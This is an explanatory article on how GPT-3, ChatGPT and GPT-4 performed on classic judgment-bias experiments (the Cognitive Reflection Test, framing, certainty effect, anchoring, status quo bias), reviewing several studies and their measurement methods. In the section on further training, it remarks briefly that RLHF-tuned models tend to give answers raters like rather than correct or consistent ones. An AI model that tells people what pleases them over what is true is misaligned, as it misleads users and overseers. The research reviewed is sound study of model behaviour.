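# Human-like judgment biases in GPT-3 and their reported disappearance in later language models

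## The psychology experiments, the models, and two ways of measuring bias

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In 2022, researchers began giving them the short puzzles and choice problems that psychologists had used since the 1970s to reveal systematic errors in human judgment. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made many of the same errors. ChatGPT and GPT-4, released in November 2022 and March 2023, seemed to no longer make them in some experiments. Researchers disagree about what changed. The change also raises the question of whether larger models have more coherent preferences, meaning that their choices fit together as if they all served one set of goals. The answers depend largely on what counts as a bias, so this section starts with the experiments on people.

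### Heuristics and fast thinking

The research goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) by Tversky and Kahneman, two psychologists at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. They argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a handful of heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgment. For example, people judge how likely a shy man is to be a librarian by how well he fits the stereotype, and pay little attention to how few librarians there are. The shortcuts mostly work, but when they fail, they fail in predictable directions. Psychologists call these predictable errors biases.

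One of their problems concerns two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, which hospital records more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys? The smaller one does, because small samples stray further from 50 percent. Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. Experienced researchers made similar errors when they relied on intuition, and several of the worst errors persisted even when the experimenters paid for correct answers.

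Later psychologists linked such errors to a distinction between two kinds of thinking, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and effortless, as when a student recognizes the math teacher's face in the doorway. System 2 is slow and deliberate, as when someone works out the square root of 19,163 by hand. Both examples come from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005), which introduced the puzzles that researchers later gave to GPT-3.

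### The bat and the ball

Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) has three items, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind before the right one. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

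x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

Subtracting 1.00 from 1.10 gives the tempting answer to the first item, 0.10, but the correct answer is half that. In the second item, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is 5 minutes, and the tempting one is 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is how long it took to cover half the lake. The correct answer is 47 days, and the tempting one is 24.

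Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got none of the three questions right, 17 percent got all three, and the average score was 1.24. Two findings are decent evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. On paper forms, people had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 beside it, but never the reverse. People also did much better on a version with a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, one costing 13 cents more than the other, because the awkward numbers lead readers to calculate.

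Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote new versions of the CRT items for language models and classified each answer as correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) or atypical (wrong in some other way). The atypical category matters because a model too weak to follow the question will also get it wrong, and that kind of error is not a sign of human-like bias. The researchers paired the CRT with semantic illusions, questions containing a false assumption that is easy to miss, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (the Ark was Noah's). Semantic illusions require general knowledge but no arithmetic, so a model should not fail them just because it is poor at arithmetic.

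### The same money, described twice

Choices between gambles work differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, retell an example that comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). Someone receives 1,000 and must then choose between a 50 percent chance of 1,000 more and a sure 500 more. In the other version the person receives 2,000 and must choose between a 50 percent chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Adding the opening gift to each option gives the final amounts:

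| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Start with 1,000 | 1,500 | even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Start with 2,000 | 1,500 | even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 |

The rows are identical, yet the majority takes the sure 500 in the first version and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues describe one set of participants answering both questions, but in the original experiment a different group answered each. The reversal is therefore between two majorities and doesn't show that any individual chose inconsistently.

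A reversal like this is a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently. The most famous case comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease threatening 600 people. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent of respondents chose the certain rescue. A second group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under one and the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die. In that group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

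In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of such results, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less to them than the one before. This makes them cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid a loss. Describing the same outcome from a different reference point can make it seem a loss instead of a gain, and so lead people to gamble instead of choosing the safer option.

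Careless reading alone does not seem to explain the effect. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report that it persisted when the same respondents answered both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes. Respondents were puzzled when shown their conflicting answers. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the safe program in one version and the risky program in the other, even though they also wanted to be consistent.

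### A sure 3,000

To say exactly what is wrong with a pair of choices one needs a standard, and the usual one is expected utility. A person assigns a number u(x), the utility, to every outcome x. The value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability p:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Under this theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest total, based on their own utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the theory a minimal account of rationality because it covers only how a person's attitudes fit together, not which desires are appropriate.

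Now take two choices, in amounts that Kahneman and Tversky made standard. The first is between 3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The second is between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Many people take the sure 3,000 in the first and the chance of 4,000 in the second. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero, which the theory allows because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Then the first choice implies

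u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000),

and the second implies

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000).

Multiplying both sides of the second line by four gives u(3,000) < 0.80 × u(4,000), which is the opposite of the first line, so no utility function satisfies both.

Either choice alone is consistent with expected utility theory. Someone who values money at its face amount should gamble in the first problem, since 80 percent of 4,000 is 3,200, and should choose the chance of 4,000 in the second. Someone whose utility rises with the square root of the money should take the sure 3,000 in the first (about 54.8 units of utility against 50.6) and the 25 percent chance of 3,000 in the second. The theory rules out combining the sure 3,000 in the first problem with the chance of 4,000 in the second. Tversky and Kahneman ran a version with smaller sums in 1981, in which one participant in ten played for real money.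 In that version, 78 percent chose a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $45, but 58 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. They called this the certainty effect, meaning that cutting an outcome's probability by a constant factor reduces its appeal more when the outcome was certain to begin with.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. One axiom, transitivity, requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Someone who violates it may pay for a series of trades, each of them attractive, and end up with the original item and less money. People who show the certainty effect violate another axiom, independence. It requires a person who prefers A to B to also prefer a 25 percent chance of A to a 25 percent chance of B when the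 remaining 75 percent brings the same outcome either way. The two problems above are related in this way, with "nothing" as the shared outcome.

Not everyone accepts independence as a requirement of reason. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky noted considerable disagreement about its merit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to expected utility as a norm. Framing effects violate a different principle, that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. This principle has no such opposition, and Kahneman and Tversky found it in every analysis of rational choice. A framing effect is therefore stronger evidence of incoherence than a violation of independence, in a person or in a model.

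### Error and shift

The questions about the ball, the hospitals and the Ark are correct-answer tasks. A researcher who knows that the ball costs 5 cents can mark a single response right or wrong, so bias shows as error. Choosing between 3,000 for sure and a gamble on 4,000 is a preference task, which has no correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky presumed that people "should be entitled to their own values". Bias in a preference task can show only as inconsistency, when responses differ between two versions of a question that should be treated the same.

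Bini and colleagues divide their questions for language models in nearly the same way, into preference questions and belief questions. Economists traditionally expect a rational agent to have preferences that fit expected utility and beliefs that follow Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Unlike preference questions, belief questions usually have an answer that one can compute.

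*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measures the shift using many control and treatment versions of each problem, with different amounts and wordings. For the certainty effect, the control offers two risky options and the treatment makes one of them certain. The bias score is the share of treatment questions on which a model picks the option that the bias favors, minus the share of control questions on which it does so. A model that picks that option 90 percent of the time in the treatment and 70 percent in the control scores 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible shift in the human direction.

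A zero on this scale is ambiguous, because a model with steady preferences scores zero and so, on average, does a model that picks at random. On a task with correct answers, random picking would at least produce visible mistakes. It is also a mistake to score a preference task as if it had correct answers. Itzhak and colleagues come close to this when they write that utility theory has rational agents choose the highest expected value. The theory concerns expected *utility*, which allows for caution. A model that always takes the sure 3,000 and also always takes the 25 percent chance of 3,000 gives up some money on average, but its choices are consistent. Their score compares two versions, so it does not penalize such a model, whereas a simple count of "irrational" choices would penalize it.

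Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, has features of both kinds of task. In the 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65. The question has a true answer, but the evidence of anchoring is the gap between the groups, which can be measured without knowing that answer. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320, but the anchoring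 is the difference between them. For language models, too, anchoring should be grouped with framing as a shift, even though it concerns a belief.

Passing one kind of test does not guarantee passing the other. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of someone who believes that tails becomes more likely after every run of heads. That person's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about coins. In people, though, results on the two kinds of test are somewhat related. Frederick compared people who solved all three CRT items with people who solved none, on a choice between a sure $100 and a 75 percent chance of $200. Among low scorers, 19 percent gambled when the amounts were gains and 54 percent when they were losses. Among high scorers the figures were 38 and 31 percent, so they did not show the usual switch toward risk when facing losses. On an eight-item version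 of the test, 82 percent of those with perfect scores preferred a 15 percent chance of $1,000,000 to a sure $500, compared with 25 percent of those who got every item wrong. Frederick did not call the gamble correct, because a link between ability and preference does not determine what a particular person should choose. The link was also found among American students and may not hold for language models.

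### From davinci to GPT-4

GPT-3 came in four sizes, which OpenAI named ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Davinci, the largest, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The original versions of all four are base models, which means OpenAI trained them only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions instead of an answer. Itzhak and colleagues saw this in early trials, so with base models they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each permitted answer and took the most likely one as its choice.

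The models that followed had further training on top:

| Model | Release | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | none |
| text-davinci-002 | early 2022 | instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | instruction tuning and RLHF |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | November 2022 | the same, for conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | the same, for conversation |

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. For text-davinci-002, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, these responses were written by people or were model outputs that had scored highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human graders compare several outputs and say which are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and OpenAI then adjusts the language model so that its outputs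 get higher predicted scores. The resulting model tends to give answers that human raters would like, which may be neither correct nor consistent with its previous answers.

The models' names are inconsistent across sources. OpenAI classed text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5, while Hagendorff and colleagues write "GPT-3-davinci-003". GPT-3.5 also had a new underlying model, so comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 measures more than the effect of tuning. Itzhak and colleagues shorten text-davinci-002 to "Davinci-002", which is also OpenAI's name for a later base model that, according to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, was not trained to follow instructions. Most outside researchers cannot compare GPT-4 before and after tuning because OpenAI did not release its base model to the public. Itzhak and colleagues had no access to that base model and used GPT-4 only as a reference point.

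The models also differ in how they answer. A language model generates each word in a single pass through its network, with no step for reconsidering it, which is why Hagendorff and colleagues compare the process to System 1. But before each new word, the model processes everything written so far, including its own output. If it first writes that the ball costs x and the bat x + 1.00, it can build on those lines, much as a person uses a notepad. Such written steps are called a chain of thought. Researchers can request or forbid them in the prompt to test how much a model's performance depends on them. Since 2024, developers have also sold reasoning models, which they train to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Hagendorff and colleagues use words like "intuition" only for convenience, and warn that a model typically works in fundamentally different ways from a human mind, even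 when their answers look alike.

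## What GPT-3 did in the classic experiments

In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3's base model, davinci, all three CRT items, including the bat-and-ball problem. They then changed the numbers, because they did not know whether the original items were in its training data. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero, so the model always produced the most probable next word.

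With the usual total of $1.10, GPT-3 answered that the ball costs 10 cents. With totals of $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, but the correct answers are 10, 15 and 35 cents. Each answer is the total minus a dollar, the same mistake people make, even when the numbers were unfamiliar. On the lily pad problem, GPT-3 halved 48 days to 24, and it also halved 20, 24 and 100 days. It gave no answer for 8, 25, 32 and 36 days.

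GPT-3 answered the original widget problem correctly, with 5 minutes, and still answered correctly when the researchers replaced the 5 with each number up to 10. From 11 to 13, it gave the tempting answer, 100 minutes. Nye and colleagues write that GPT-3 gives the "gut" response on the classic CRT problems, but in their own results it did so on only two of the three originals.

They wanted to show that a language model needs a separate program to check its logic. GPT-3 alone correctly answered 29 percent of 200 questions about very short stories, such as where the apple is after Daniel picks it up and walks to the garden. All 200 answers were right when GPT-3 only translated each sentence into a simple command and an ordinary program kept track of the people and objects. Evidently, GPT-3 could not reliably keep the facts consistent even though it could read the sentences.

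### Twelve vignettes

The most thorough early study was *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Binz and Schulz treated the model as a participant in psychology experiments. They began with twelve vignettes, short written scenarios that end in a question, and recorded one answer to each at temperature zero. The supplement to their June 2022 preprint (Binz and Schulz, 2022) contains the exact prompts and answers.

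One vignette describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. The task is to choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. GPT-3 chose the second option anyway, as people tend to do. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

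Another concerns a taxi in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85 percent of cabs are green and 15 percent blue. A witness who identifies colors correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab was blue. A blue cab correctly identified has probability 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and a green cab mistaken for blue has probability 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) ≈ 0.41.

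People commonly neglect how few cabs are blue and answer something near 0.80, the witness's accuracy. GPT-3 answered 0.4.

The third new problem is Peter Wason's card selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the cards to turn over are the A and the 7. Most people turn over the A and the 4, but GPT-3 correctly chose the A and the 7.

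| Vignette | Correct answer | Usual human error | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | bank teller | feminist bank teller | feminist bank teller |
| Cab | about 0.41 | near 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Two hospitals | the smaller | about the same | about the same |
| Wason's cards | A and 7 | A and 4 | A and 7 |
| Bat and ball | 5 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Widgets | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
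| Lily pads | 47 days | 24 days | 24 days |

GPT-3 answered four of the other five vignettes correctly. Three of those four were about causes, such as which flowers to remove from a bouquet to prevent an allergic reaction, and one asked for the best question to find out why a boy is late for school. The fifth vignette asked which of two medical tests better distinguishes two diseases. GPT-3 made the common human mistake of choosing the test that usually comes out positive for the more likely disease.

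GPT-3 answered six of the twelve vignettes correctly, and Binz and Schulz judged all twelve answers to be human-like. They counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a typical human mistake, so a perfect reasoner would also have scored twelve out of twelve. The evidence of human-like bias is in the six errors, each of which was the mistake people usually make. Three of those errors were on the CRT items.

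Binz and Schulz say that Nye and colleagues observed the same CRT errors, but the two studies' results differ on the widget problem. The prompts differed slightly, and perhaps the models did too. Binz and Schulz call their model "Davinci" and describe it as trained to predict text, but they don't specify a version. By June 2022 OpenAI also offered the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, so their results may not come from the base model.

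### The same vignettes, slightly changed

Binz and Schulz doubted their own vignette results for two reasons. The problems are famous, so GPT-3's training data probably included them or similar ones. Small changes to the wording also produced answers that looked much less human.

The researchers changed four of the vignettes. In one, they listed Wason's cards in the order 4, 7, A, K. GPT-3 now chose the A and the K, although the order doesn't affect the correct answer. The K is irrelevant because the rule concerns only vowels, and it isn't the card people usually pick by mistake. In another, they kept the description of the green and blue cabs but asked for the probability that the cab was black. GPT-3 answered 0.2, which is the witness's error rate in the problem. In a third, they wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the *bat*, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still answered that the ball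 costs 10 cents.

The fourth experiment involved a box that makes a sound when certain objects are on it. According to the prompt, a green object sets it off, a yellow one does not, and the box had sounded with both on it. GPT-3 answered that the box would not have sounded without the yellow object. When then asked about the green object alone, it answered that the box would sound. The first answer is wrong, and it contradicts the second, because removing the yellow object leaves only the green one.

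Binz and Schulz treat all of these as errors that people would not make. That is convincing for the black cab but less certain for the bat that costs more than itself. A hurried reader could easily take the second "bat" for "ball" and answer 10 cents, much as people often miss the mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Binz and Schulz do not report testing people on the altered versions.

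An error in the original Wason prompt also suggests that GPT-3 was recalling the answer. The prompt described cards with a number on one side and a colored patch on the other, then listed letters and numbers and asked about vowels. GPT-3 gave the textbook answer to this version but failed the reordered one. A model that had learned the usual answer to a familiar text might well do this, but working through the rule should have let it handle the new order. Four altered problems with one answer each are too few to establish whether GPT-3 relied on recall, and later researchers tested this with newly written items.

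### Thirteen thousand gambles

To test GPT-3 on less famous problems, Binz and Schulz gave it more than 13,000 choices between two gambles from an existing research dataset. They scored the choices by regret, the difference in expected payoff between the better option and the one chosen. For example, an 80 percent chance of $4,000 is worth $3,200 on average, so taking a sure $3,000 instead gives a regret of $200.

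Of the four sizes of GPT-3, the three smaller ones (ada, babbage and curie) did no better than random choice, so it makes little sense to ask whether they have human biases about risk. The largest did better than chance, but its regret was still clearly higher than that of people on the same problems.

Low regret is evidence that GPT-3 took account of the amounts and probabilities, but it does not show whether the choices were consistent with one another, since even someone who is consistently cautious has some regret.

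Binz and Schulz tested how much the wording mattered on 2,500 of the gambles, using twelve prompts that varied the currency, the labels of the options, and whether the prompt asked a question or made a request. GPT-3 performed better than chance but worse than people with ten of the prompts, and did not do significantly better than chance with the other two.

GPT-3 had mixed results in tasks where it had to learn from experience. When it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs, its average regret was lower than people's (2.72 against 3.24). Unlike people, however, it did not deliberately try the less familiar option when many rounds remained, and tended to pick the option it had seen more often. This preference grew stronger when the researchers replaced the casino in the story with investment funds and kept the labels F and J.

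Another task tests whether a player acts from habit or plans ahead. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes lands on the other, and then looks for treasure. If a ship lands on the wrong planet and the player finds treasure there, a player acting from habit will tend to take the same ship again, while one who plans ahead will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. GPT-3 tended to switch. In their preprint, Binz and Schulz noted that this conflicts with the CRT results, in which GPT-3 consistently gave the intuitive answer. The conflict is one reason not to describe GPT-3 as capable only of fast, intuitive thinking.

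### Six biases, measured in pairs

Binz and Schulz then looked for six biases from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work. Each test compares two problems between which people's preferences shift in a known direction. The method has four steps:

1. Present a problem with two options, labeled F and J, and end the prompt just before the letter that states the choice.
2. Record the probability that the model assigns to F, in both orders of the options.
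3. Convert that probability into odds, the chance of choosing F divided by the chance of not choosing it.
4. Divide the odds in one problem by the odds in the other and take the logarithm. The result, the log-odds ratio, is positive if the model's preference shifts in the same direction as people's, and zero if it does not shift.

Their framing test used the pair of problems in which someone starts with either $1,000 or $2,000 and the final amounts are the same. GPT-3 chose the gamble with probability 0.515 when the prompt described gains and 0.617 when it described losses. The odds of choosing the gamble were about 1.5 times as high for losses as for gains (a log odds ratio of about 0.4), which is a shift in the same direction as people's.

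By this measure Binz and Schulz found three of the six biases in GPT-3: the framing effect, the certainty effect, and the overweighting of small probabilities, meaning that a difference between two small chances counts for more than it should. They did not find the other three. These were the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses; the isolation effect, in which people ignore a stage that two options share; and a sensitivity to magnitude, in which the step from 10 to 20 dollars feels larger than the step from 110 to 120. (The published definition of the reflection effect has gains and losses the wrong way round, but the list of comparisons in the supplement has the right direction.)

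The probabilities in the supplement are less clear-cut than a count of three out of six. The table shows how often GPT-3 would choose the riskier option in five of the pairs.

| What changes between the two problems | First problem | Second problem | Shift in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains become losses, same final amounts | 52% | 62% | up |
| Sure 2,400 or a near-certain gamble; then both cut to about one chance in three | 20% | 39% | up |
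| Sure 3,000 or 80% chance of 4,000; then both chances cut to a quarter | 28% | 22% | up |
| 90% chance of 3,000 or 45% of 6,000; then 0.2% or 0.1% | 6% | 49% | up |
| 25% chance of 3,000 or 20% of 4,000; then the same choice in two stages | 22% | 67% | down |

GPT-3 showed a small framing effect. Most people choose the sure amount under one framing and the gamble under the other, whereas GPT-3 slightly favored the gamble under both. It showed the certainty effect in the pair of problems with a sure 2,400, but not in the better-known pair with a sure 3,000. There it mostly chose the safer option in both problems, as a consistently cautious person would.

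The last row shows the isolation effect. In the two-stage version, the game ends with nothing 75 percent of the time. Otherwise the player gets either a sure 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, having chosen between them before the game starts. Overall, the options are a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance (0.25 × 0.80) of 4,000, the same as in the one-stage version. People tend to ignore the first stage and take the sure 3,000. GPT-3 moved 45 points in the opposite direction.

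Binz and Schulz correctly report this as the absence of a human bias, but it is a far larger inconsistency than the framing effect they did find. Another case is the choice between a 0.1 percent chance of $5,000 and a sure $5. People often choose the gamble when the money is a gain and the sure amount when it is a loss, which is why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern, choosing the gamble 10 percent of the time for gains and 83 percent of the time for losses. A model can lack a human bias and still be incoherent, and a score that counts only shifts in the human direction will miss that incoherence.

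Contamination also remained a problem. Binz and Schulz describe the tasks in this part of their study as procedurally generated, and so absent from the training data. But the pairs used to test for biases kept the famous amounts from 1979, such as 3,000 against 4,000. GPT-3 often departed from the published human pattern, which is evidence against simple recitation. Still, each result comes from one wording of each problem, and the checks with twelve prompts covered regret rather than the six biases.

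### GPT-3 as an economic subject

Some economists saw a use for a model that responds like a person. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), John Horton of MIT proposed running experiments on GPT-3 before or alongside experiments on people. A researcher would describe a person's political views or beliefs in the prompt, and the model would answer as that person.

One experiment tested for status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. In William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's original 1988 study, people divided a safety budget between cars and highways, and tended to choose the division presented as the current one. Horton gave simulated subjects different views on the importance of the two programs and presented each possible division in turn as the current budget. The model, text-davinci-003, also favored the current division.

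Such a shift between versions is easier to interpret in language models than in people. A model keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so the same simulated person can answer every version without noticing the manipulation, whereas many human experiments have to compare different groups. But preferring an existing budget is not always a mistake, because changing a program can be costly and its present size may reflect earlier deliberation.

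Horton also used a well-known question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 percent of people in the original survey called the increase unfair. Simulated conservatives were more tolerant of it than simulated socialists, but the wording used to describe the increase made little difference. In a third experiment, GPT-3 played an employer choosing between job applicants. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the average wage of the worker it hired by $1.83, from $13.33, and shifted its choices slightly toward more experienced applicants. This shift is human-like, since a field experiment with real employers had found a similar one, but it is not a bias.

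Horton, Filippas and Manning revised the paper in February 2026 and call the GPT-3 results "woefully out-of-date". They repeated the budget experiment with GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, collecting 6,999 choices. All five models were more likely to choose a division of the budget when it was presented as the current one. This multiplied the odds by about 2.5 for GPT-4, the largest effect of the five, and by about 1.4 for GPT-4o. Human-like errors had reportedly disappeared in GPT-4, among other models, but at least this bias toward the current option remained.

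### Framing and anchoring

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the most direct early tests of framing and anchoring. Most of its experiments concern models that write computer code, mainly OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. Jones and Steinhardt used human biases to get ideas about how such models might fail.

The framing experiment placed an irrelevant function, ending in a line such as "return False", before a programming problem. Codex normally solved 33 percent of the 164 problems. With the irrelevant function, it solved between 2 and 11 percent, depending on the line, and on average it copied that line into 81 percent of its answers. The anchoring experiment instead used a function that began correctly and then went wrong. When the prompt also included the first line of the correct solution, Codex's success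 rate fell from 47 percent without the faulty function to 30 percent with it. About 61 percent of its programs contained the faulty function's loop, and 39 percent were exact copies of the whole function.

These effects are large, but they differ from what psychologists mean by framing and anchoring. Programming problems have correct answers, and the irrelevant function does not describe the same choice in another way. Code files often contain similar functions one after another, so repeating what came before often helps a model predict code. Jones and Steinhardt make the related point that predicting likely text can conflict with doing what the user wants.

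Their experiments on GPT-3 are closer to the originals. To test framing, they used the disease problem and varied the number of people at risk from 60 to 6,000 and the gamble's chance of saving everyone from one in six to five in six. They also switched the order and labels of the options, for a total of 704 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-3 chose the gamble, alongside Tversky and Kahneman's results for humans.

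| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, below one half | 11% | 60% | 49 points |
| GPT-3, one half | 22% | 47% | 25 points |
| GPT-3, above one half | 84% | 94% | 9 points |
| People, one third | 28% | 78% | 50 points |

In the range of probabilities that includes the original problem, the effect is about as large as in people, and the majority choice reverses between the two descriptions. The researchers balanced the labels and order of the options, so a habit of choosing "A" or the first option cannot explain this. At probabilities above one half, the effect nearly disappears because GPT-3 usually chose the gamble under either description. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, but they had no human data for those probabilities.

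This is the best evidence of a framing effect in GPT-3, much stronger than the 10-point shift Binz and Schulz found with money. But the two studies used different problems, and the disease problem is so well known that GPT-3 could have learned the human pattern from text about it. Varying the numbers makes a memorized answer less likely, but every prompt kept the familiar structure. Jones and Steinhardt used a version they call "davinci-002", which in 2022 almost certainly meant the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, so their result does not show that the base model had the same bias.

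The evidence on anchoring is much thinner. Jones and Steinhardt took 14 questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, such as how long the Mississippi is, and gave them to an earlier version of GPT-3, "davinci-001". Before each question they stated a bound, such as that the river is longer than 1,000 miles. They set the bounds 20 or 50 percent above and below the true answer and compared GPT-3's estimates with and without them.

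Each question had one upper and one lower bound, which gave 28 prompts at each distance. At 50 percent, GPT-3's estimate moved toward the anchor in 12 cases, away in 3, stayed the same in 4 and was gibberish in 9. At 20 percent, it moved toward the anchor in 8 cases, away in 3, stayed the same in 3 and was gibberish in 14. Estimates moved toward the anchor clearly more often than away from it, but about 41 percent of all answers were unusable.

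Even the usable answers are only loosely comparable to human anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune produced a visibly random number, whereas a statement that a river is longer than 1,000 miles is information that a sensible reader might adjust to. About two thirds of GPT-3's updated estimates repeated the anchor. An estimate of exactly 1,000 miles is an error because it contradicts the statement, but it looks more like copying than like a person starting from a number and adjusting too little. GPT-3 therefore showed a substantial framing effect that later models could lose, but there was barely a reliable measurement of its anchoring to compare them with.

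## The case that the biases grew with scale and vanished with ChatGPT

Binz and Schulz had only three CRT answers from GPT-3, all to famous problems it could have memorized. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models on 200 new problems. They found that human-like errors became more common as the models grew, then much less common with ChatGPT. Their study is the main source for the view that the biases disappeared.

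### Two hundred new problems

The researchers used 50 problems modeled on each of the three CRT items, plus 50 semantic illusions. In one bat-and-ball problem, a hat and a coffee table together cost $1.20 and the hat costs $1 more than the table. The table costs 10 cents, and the tempting answer is 20 cents. In one lily-pad problem, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full after 59 days, and the tempting answer is 30. In one widget problem, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the question is how long 4 people need to tailor 4. The correct answer is 7 hours, and the tempting one is 4.

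The illusions included "What country is Sydney the capital of?" and "Why did Pablo Picasso cut off his ear?" A correct response had to point out the false assumption. (Australia's capital is Canberra, and Van Gogh, not Picasso, cut off his ear.) Freelance assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the illusions and the lily-pad problems, which reduces the risk that the researchers picked questions to suit their theory. A program generated the other two sets.

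The ten models were GPT-1, the largest GPT-2, the three smaller sizes of GPT-3, three successive versions of davinci (text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-003), ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had tuned all three davinci versions to follow instructions, so the study has no results for the davinci base model. Each model answered each problem once, at temperature zero, and the researchers scored the answers by hand.

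They also recruited 500 people online in June 2023 and gave each of them one problem of every type. They excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other help, and the rest got 38 percent of the CRT problems right. Frederick's participants had averaged 41 percent on the originals, so the new problems were about as hard.

### More tempting answers, then far fewer

The table gives the percentage of correct, tempting and other (atypical) answers for the seven most recent models.

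| Model | CRT: correct | CRT: tempting | CRT: other | Illusions: correct | Illusions: tempting | Illusions: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15 | under 5 | over 80 | 2 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-3 curie | 15 | 21 | 64 | 4 | 70 | 26 |
| text-davinci-001 | 3 | 70 | 27 | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| text-davinci-002 | 3 | 87 | 10 | 8 | 78 | 14 |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 | 18 | 72 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 | 74 | 24 | 2 |
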